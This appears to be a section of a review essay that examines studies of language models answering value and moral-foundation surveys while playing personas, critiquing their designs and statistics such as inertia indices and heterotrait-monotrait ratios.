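The default is the score a model tends towards whichever persona it plays. Because it is the same for every persona, it does not affect the correlation, so a model that leans strongly towards tolerance could produce the same correlation as a model with no leaning. The correlation depends on what the model has learned about which values go together in people, for example that devout people tend to respect authority. A model can know this without leaning towards those values itself. To learn about the default, researchers have to look at the average over all personas, or at how little the answers change between personas.

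### Personas that state their values

Greco and colleagues described their personas with ten variables based on the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in other people. Each variable has two to four possible values, and the researchers used every combination once, which gave 93,312 personas. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B wrote a profile of each persona, then answered the ten map questions and the MFQ-2 as that persona.

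The map results are almost circular, because they mostly test the model's reading comprehension. The prompt for the profiles required one or two sentences on each of the ten variables and forbade contradictions. Nine of the ten map questions correspond directly to one of these variables, so the profile already contains the answers. For example, a profile might say that a teacher is very proud of her country, and the model then has to answer how proud she is. The model has to infer only the answer about respect for authority.

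The MFQ-2 is a better test because the ten variables do not include moral foundations. The table shows how the average score for each foundation changed with one of the variables.

| Foundation | Change in the persona | Average score before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not at all proud of the nation to very proud | 2.77 to 4.61 | 1.84 |
| Purity | Religion not at all important to quite important | 2.55 to 4.09 | 1.53 |
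| Authority | Religion not at all important to very important | 3.53 to 4.42 | 0.89 |
| Equality | Materialist to postmaterialist | 1.81 to 2.76 | 0.94 |
| Care | Materialist to postmaterialist | 4.14 to 4.82 | 0.68 |
| Proportionality | Materialist to postmaterialist | 4.82 to 4.19 | −0.62 |

Loyalty and purity follow the cultural variables most closely. If loyalty scores are roughly normally distributed at each level of national pride, the published averages and quartiles imply a correlation of about 0.84 between the two. But this result is also partly circular, since several of the questionnaire's loyalty items are about one's country. The result for authority is more informative. Besides religiosity, four variables each changed the authority score by 0.47 to 0.85 points. One of them was attitudes to gender roles, which don't obviously overlap with the wording of the authority items.

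Greco and colleagues conclude that care, equality and, to a lesser extent, proportionality are culturally invariant. The average scores do not support this for equality, which changed slightly more with materialism (a correlation of about 0.5, by the same rough method) than authority did with religiosity (about 0.4). Equality may seem invariant because Greco and colleagues looked at the share of personas scoring 4 or more, which rose only from 0.1% to 4.4%. Nearly all the personas scored below 4 on equality, so even a large change in the average hardly affected this share.

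In 16 of the 18 groups for which Greco and colleagues publish care scores, at least half of the personas have the maximum score of 5, so care could not rise much further in these groups, whatever their culture. The average care score over all the personas is about 4.5. This high average may reflect the model's default, though real people with the same characteristics might also score high.

#### A correlation created by the design

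Across the personas, self-expression values correlate negatively with secular-rational values. In the human data behind the map, the two axes should be roughly uncorrelated, because principal components analysis with varimax rotation produces components that are uncorrelated in the data it uses. The difference might suggest that the model misrepresents how these values are related.

The set of personas is a more likely explanation. Real people's answers to the ten questions are correlated, and the weights of the two axes make them uncorrelated only when the answers have those correlations. Greco and colleagues used every combination once, which removed nearly all the correlations between the variables. A devout persona is as likely as an atheist one to find abortion always justifiable. A quarter of the personas are also "not at all happy", far more than in any ordinary survey. On the map,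 very happy and trusting personas concentrate in the corner for self-expression and traditional values, and unhappy and distrustful ones in the opposite corner. With so many personas at these extremes, the axes could correlate negatively even if the model played each persona perfectly.

Because the researchers set religiosity and national pride independently, the design cannot show whether the model associates them with each other. It can still show whether the model associates either one with something the profile leaves out, such as a moral foundation. Before comparing the correlation between the axes with the human figure, a researcher would have to weight the personas so that each combination is as common as it is among real people.

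#### A second model's judgement

Greco and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro rate how strongly each value of each variable implies each moral foundation, and used the ratings to predict the personas' MFQ-2 scores. Averaging the ratings over all ten variables predicted the scores poorly. The match improved when they used only the most relevant variables for each foundation, especially for loyalty, authority and purity. Some improvement was to be expected, because they chose the variables that best predicted the MFQ-2 scores. Both the ratings and the MFQ-2 scores come from language models, so their agreement shows that two models link culture to morality in similar ways, which may or may not be accurate.

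Not all of these patterns appear in other models. National pride alone best predicted loyalty for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, but the procedure usually selected six variables for Llama 3.1 8B. For care, it usually selected six variables for gpt-oss-20B and always selected only religiosity for Qwen3.5-9B. The link between pride and loyalty is therefore more dependable than any conclusion about which cultures care most.

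### Personas with one stated value

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave their models much less information. They tested whether six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, reproduce the structure of values that Schwartz found in people. Each model completed the 57-item portrait questionnaire, which scores 19 values, 300 times with each of five prompts.

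| Prompt | What it tells the model about the respondent |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Names | A title and a surname |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and a hobby |
| Generated persona | A character that the model made up in two or three sentences |
| Value anchor | One thing that matters to the person, such as "obeying all rules and laws" |

The researchers compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. First, they checked whether the models ranked the 19 values in the same order as people. Then they calculated correlations between the values across the 300 runs and used multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into distances on a flat map. In human data, this map approximately reproduces Schwartz's circle.

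The basic prompt did not produce a human-like population. The value anchor came closest, reproducing both the human ranking and the circle. The ranking is weaker evidence of likeness to humans, because nearly all societies rank the values in much the same order. The basic prompt does not describe the respondent, so little differs between runs except random sampling and the male or female wording of the questionnaire. The correlations therefore largely reflect noise, and the prompt's failure does not prove that the models' values are incoherent.

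The value anchors might seem as circular as the profiles in the previous study, since they come from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. But each anchor names only one value, and the model has to infer the other 18. Suppose that a model simply raised its rating of the named value and left the rest alone. If each of the 19 values served as the anchor equally often, the correlation between any two of them would be

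r = −(1/19)² / [(1/19) × (18/19)] = −1/18 ≈ −0.06

All pairs would then be equally far apart, and no circle would appear. A circle appears only if the model rates neighbouring values higher and opposite values lower. For instance, it has to infer that someone who obeys all rules probably also cares about tradition and is less interested in excitement.

The models have therefore learned how people's values go together, perhaps from how people write about their lives or from the many published descriptions of Schwartz's circle. But the same model plays the rule-follower and the thrill-seeker equally readily, and the circle depends on the differences between these roles, so it provides no evidence that the model prefers either.

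If a model has learned that people who value self-direction tend to be tolerant, its personas' scores on Schwartz's questionnaire will correlate with their positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map. This correlation could match the one found in people even if the model's results on the two surveys were unrelated when it answered without a persona.

### Personas with no stated values

A model's own leaning is easier to detect when the persona description specifies less. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) used personas with randomly chosen demographic characteristics, such as age, income, occupation, religion and country, but no stated values. Seven models, since replaced by newer ones, each answered two questionnaires as 200 of these personas. The questionnaires were the 57-item portrait questionnaire and the MFQ-30, a predecessor of the MFQ-2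 that has a single fairness foundation in place of equality and proportionality.

Lee and colleagues use the term "inertia" for answers that hardly change with the persona. They measure it for each dimension d as

I(d) = 1 − H(d) / log₂ 6

where H(d) is the entropy of the answers in bits, and 6 is the number of answer options. The index is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all six options. If they are split evenly between two options, H is 1 and the index is 0.61.

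| MFQ-30 foundation | Inertia | Difference between answers with and without a persona | Share of answers in two adjacent options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Ingroup loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

The middle column uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. In all seven models, harm and fairness had the highest inertia and changed least when the researchers added personas.

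The portrait questionnaire produced a similar contrast in a separate analysis of three models. Changing the persona's religion had a large effect on tradition, whose average ranged from 2.48 for personas with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas (d = 1.42). It had only a small effect on universalism (d = 0.32), the value closest to harm and fairness. The persona's sex had almost no effect on any value.

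The results suggest that the same kind of default persists on both questionnaires. Concern for others stays high for almost any persona, while support for tradition and authority varies much more by persona. This is some of the best evidence of a leaning that extends beyond one framework, but it is indirect because the main analysis does not correlate scores on the two questionnaires, and the two findings use different statistics and partly different models. Both questionnaires also use six-point ratings, so a preference for high numbers could affect them in similar ways.

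Inertia does not always indicate a default either. Most people would agree that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, so real respondents' answers about harm probably cluster near the top of the scale too. Demographics also predict many values only weakly, so a model that gives a farmer and a clerk the same score for fairness may be making a reasonable guess about both. Without the same index for real people, it is hard to tell how much of the inertia is specific to models.

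#### How stable the default is

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three separate sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about 0.99 between the sets on both questionnaires. They take this as evidence that the bias is in the models rather than in the personas. But each set is a random sample from the same pool, and averages over 200 personas will be similar even if every persona answers differently.

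The models' answers without a persona are a more relevant comparison. The value dimensions came in nearly the same order with and without personas, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so on average the personas did not replace the models' usual priorities.

The default was less stable when Lee and colleagues shuffled the items of the MFQ-30. They report a correlation of 0.77 between results from the original and shuffled orders, but the five averages they publish correlate at only 0.49. In the original order, harm had the highest average and authority the lowest. In the shuffled order, purity had the highest and ingroup loyalty the lowest. These averages are relative to the model's overall level of agreement, so they don't contradict the finding that harm scores are high, but they cast doubt on the exact order of a model's moral priorities.

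### Scales that correlate too closely

A model may reproduce which values go together but exaggerate how closely they are related. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the demographic profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 items as each employee. The items came from four questionnaires on work performance, engagement at work, attitudes to organisational change and engagement with such change. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of all 263 employees in the original study. None of the questionnaires measures cultural values, so applying the results to value surveys is an inference.

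To assess discriminant validity, they used the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares the correlations between the items of two scales with the correlations within each scale:

HTMT = r̄_AB / √(r̄_AA × r̄_BB)

Here r̄_AB is the average correlation between an item of scale A and an item of scale B. The other two terms are the average correlations between different items within each scale. If items correlate at 0.60 within A, at 0.50 within B and at 0.30 between the two, the ratio is 0.30 / √0.30, or 0.55. A ratio near 1 means that items from different scales are as closely related as items from the same scale, so the two scales are very unlikely to measure different things. Researchers often treat a ratio above 0.85 as a failure of discriminant validity.

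Each of the four questionnaires has three subscales, which gives three pairs of subscales per questionnaire and 12 in total. In the employees' answers, four of the 12 pairs (33%) exceeded 0.85. In the models' answers, an average of 67% did. Mistral Large 3 and one version of Grok 4.1 exceeded the threshold on 11 pairs, and only Qwen 3.5 397B matched the employees' 33%.

Response bias could produce this result if its strength varies between personas. For example, if items correlate at 0.50 within each scale and at 0.30 between scales, the ratio is 0.60. If a bias common to all the items accounts for half of the variation in each answer, the correlations rise to 0.75 and 0.65, and the ratio to 0.87. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two other possible causes. A model may reduce a detailed persona to a single impression, such as "hardworking", and base every answer on it, or it may keep repeating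 a number it chose early. The models answered all 68 items in one reply, which would make either easier, but the researchers have not tested whether separating the items lowers the ratio.

Some models also exaggerated the connections between questionnaires, which matters more for comparing frameworks. Among the real employees, attitudes to change were related to performance partly through engagement at work, with an indirect effect of 0.16. For five of the models, this effect was between 0.69 and 1.19, though MiniMax M3 reproduced the human effect almost exactly. The models also produced significant indirect effects on four of seven other paths for which the human data showed none.

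The same models were much better at predicting differences between groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched a simulated employee between manager and non-manager, the answers shifted in the same direction as human answers in 99.6% of cases, and by about the same amount on average. A model can therefore predict how two groups differ and still make each respondent's answers too consistent. This fits Libovický's finding that models' answers to different survey questions correlate more strongly with one another than Americans' answers do.

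Cultural value surveys may have the same problem. If two measures of individualism correlated at 0.90 across personas representing average citizens, but only about 0.66 across real countries, the model would be treating distinct ideas as nearly the same. Researchers can check for this by calculating the ratio for both the personas and a human sample. Each model needs its own check because the 37 models differed widely.
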